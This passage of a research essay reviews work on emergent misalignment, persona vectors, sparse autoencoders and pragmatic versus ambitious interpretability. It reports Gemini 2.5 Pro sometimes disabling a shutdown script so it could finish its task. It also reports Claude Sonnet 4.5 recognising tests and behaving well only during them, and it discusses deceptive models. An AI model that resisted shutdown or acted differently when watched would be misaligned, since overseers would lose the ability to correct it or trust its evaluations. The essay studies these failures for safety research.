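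1 − 2t / (s√r)

where 1 is a perfect match, s is the strength of the fault's signal, t is the strength of the task's signal, and r is the number of roughly equal parts into which the task's signal divides. If the fault's signal is ten times as strong and the task has 25 parts, the overlap is at least 1 − 2/(10 × 5) = 0.96. If the signals are equally strong and the task has four parts, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. The researchers chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and a subtle fault in a large mixed dataset might not.

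Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used an even simpler repair: stopping training earlier. They saved copies of models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, this copy had learned 93% of the task on average, and 75% and 87% in the two worst cases. Early stopping was less dependable with medical training data, where it avoided a spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

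So the second premise is true only in a weak sense. A method that targets what the failures share needs some representation of it, but this can be a list of numbers nobody has interpreted, and early stopping needs no representation.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

The third premise is better supported. GRASP removes the strongest shared pattern whether or not it is harmful, and in other data that pattern might be a professional tone the developer wants to keep. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

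In one of their GRASP experiments, the researchers trained a small model on subtly wrong medical advice and treated giving that advice as the task. They wanted the model to keep doing so without misbehaving on other subjects. GRASP achieved this, cutting misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% while leaving the medical answers as bad as before. A hospital would consider the repair a failure because the model still gave wrong medical advice. Developers can't tell from these figures which result they should want.

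The fourth premise is weaker, because people can recognise a fault without being able to define it. The participants who built filters for YouTube comments found labelling easiest when they could recognise what they wanted to filter but couldn't define it. A developer could judge a direction in a model's activations in the same way, by reading pairs of answers, one with the direction and one without it, and choosing the better one.

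Language matters more when several people have to agree. A manager, an engineer and a regulator could read the same 50 answers and object to different things. They need a written statement to find out whether they mean the same fault and to apply what they decide to new cases.

All of these experiments also used written standards. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, wrote 240 prompts covering eight kinds of misalignment and had a language model score the answers. But a standard describes how a model should behave, and it doesn't have to explain why a particular model falls short. Alignment work seems to depend more on written standards than on written explanations of failures.

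### Convincing, accurate and useful descriptions

When researchers do write an explanation, it may convince its readers without being accurate, or be accurate without leading to a better repair.

The name of a persona vector can be convincing in this way. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three small models on answers full of made-up facts while adding a "hallucination" vector. At the highest vector strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 72% to 4% in one model and from 61% to 22% in another. Yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher in all three. The training data had made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests, so part of the safety gain may have come from undoing that damage. Each figure comes from a single run. Even so, a developer who relied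 on the name would have expected a large effect on hallucination and little on anything else.

Checking whether a description is accurate is also difficult. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* that researchers often judge descriptions of a vision model's features by how well CLIP matches the words to the images, or by looking. Neither method measures whether the description is faithful to the feature.

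Drake and Eberstadt show how an accurate description could lead to a harmful repair. They found a direction in a model's activations that represented a misaligned persona. Adding it to another model produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, so it is fair to say that a misaligned persona helps cause such answers. That description might lead a developer to push a model away from the persona during training. When the researchers did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a large model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Random pushes of the same size caused no increase.

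Removing the direction had the opposite effect, cutting misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in the large model, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Training may compensate for a constant push, while removal leaves nothing to compensate for. That would also fit the finding that adding an "evil" vector during training makes a model less evil. The description doesn't tell the developer whether to try a constant push or removal.

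A description can also be useful without being accurate, as "buns" was for repairing a classifier that missed blond men.

### Judging interpretability by its results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost in full. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, summarised the change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a real safety goal.

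The DeepMind team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how closely they rebuilt activations from a few features, without learning whether they were useful. When team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, so nobody has to say what any feature means. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting spurious correlations. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

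The simplest method that works can involve words. In one of the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they added a statement to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. In this case a verbal explanation led to a repair, although someone might have tried the same statement without reading the reasoning.

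One reader objected that nobody can predict the value of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and a rule that favours quick results might have stopped them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, and allows exploration for a limited time before asking for a test. The team's position seems right for repairing known failures, but less convincing for failures nobody has thought of, since a proxy task has to start from some idea of the problem. The team itself warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now".

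### Understanding models before they become too powerful

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more ambitious in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that people can't rule out deception by watching a model's behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well. He also considers it unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would show a wide range of problems, so that developers could try to fix them and scan the model again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

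The strongest objection is that such a scan may not arrive in time and that simpler tools may do much of its job. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, while Anthropic had found about 30 million in a medium-sized one. The audits published in 2026 were still far from his goal. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence. Amodei accepts that AI may advance faster than interpretability, but he sees this as a reason to invest more in interpretability and to gain time through export controls on chips.

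A case that the DeepMind team describes supports parts of both positions. Anthropic's usual tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Behaviour alone had been misleading, as Amodei feared, but a simple subtraction revealed the problem. The researchers still had to suspect that the model was recognising the tests, which is easy to put into words.

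### Teaching people and inventing words

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) treat human understanding as valuable in itself. They want models to hold conversations that teach people about the models, while tracking what each person knows and finds confusing. Otherwise, they argue, people will fall behind as models improve. Nanda co-wrote the paper with four others, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.

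A deceptive model could teach people something false. Kim and colleagues concede that examining a model's internals may be safer when the stakes are high, and they recommend using conversation while most models still cooperate. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, because a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change. They offer this as a thought experiment and report no test of it.

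An honest model may not know why it fails either. Kim and colleagues reply that the person and the model could work out the reason together, with the person proposing cases and the model showing how it responds. They would measure success by whether the person can predict or improve the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that a method with no explanation might improve it just as well.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so a familiar label can hide how a machine's concept differs from the human one. If a unit in a network responds to something like sentiment, they would give it a new name as a reminder that the match is imperfect. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the "hallucination" vector would also benefit from a new name.

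Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers representing each word, using examples of preferred answers. One word let users control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could use it in a prompt and study the result. Such a word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it.

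Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to write a longer description using existing words, but argue that long descriptions are hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, people would struggle to talk about a houseboat. They also cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. This shows that experts can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but not that a new word for a model's fault would help anyone repair it. The experiments with new words changed the length and style of answers, not a hidden aim.

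More recently, some researchers have stopped assuming that the reader is human. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models that an AI agent redesigned to be easier for other AI agents to interpret. Language models also did the testing, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the results apply to people. If AI agents take over most diagnosis and repair, a human-readable explanation may add little to the repair itself. People would still need one to check whether the agents had fixed the right thing, at least where they don't trust the tests to show this.
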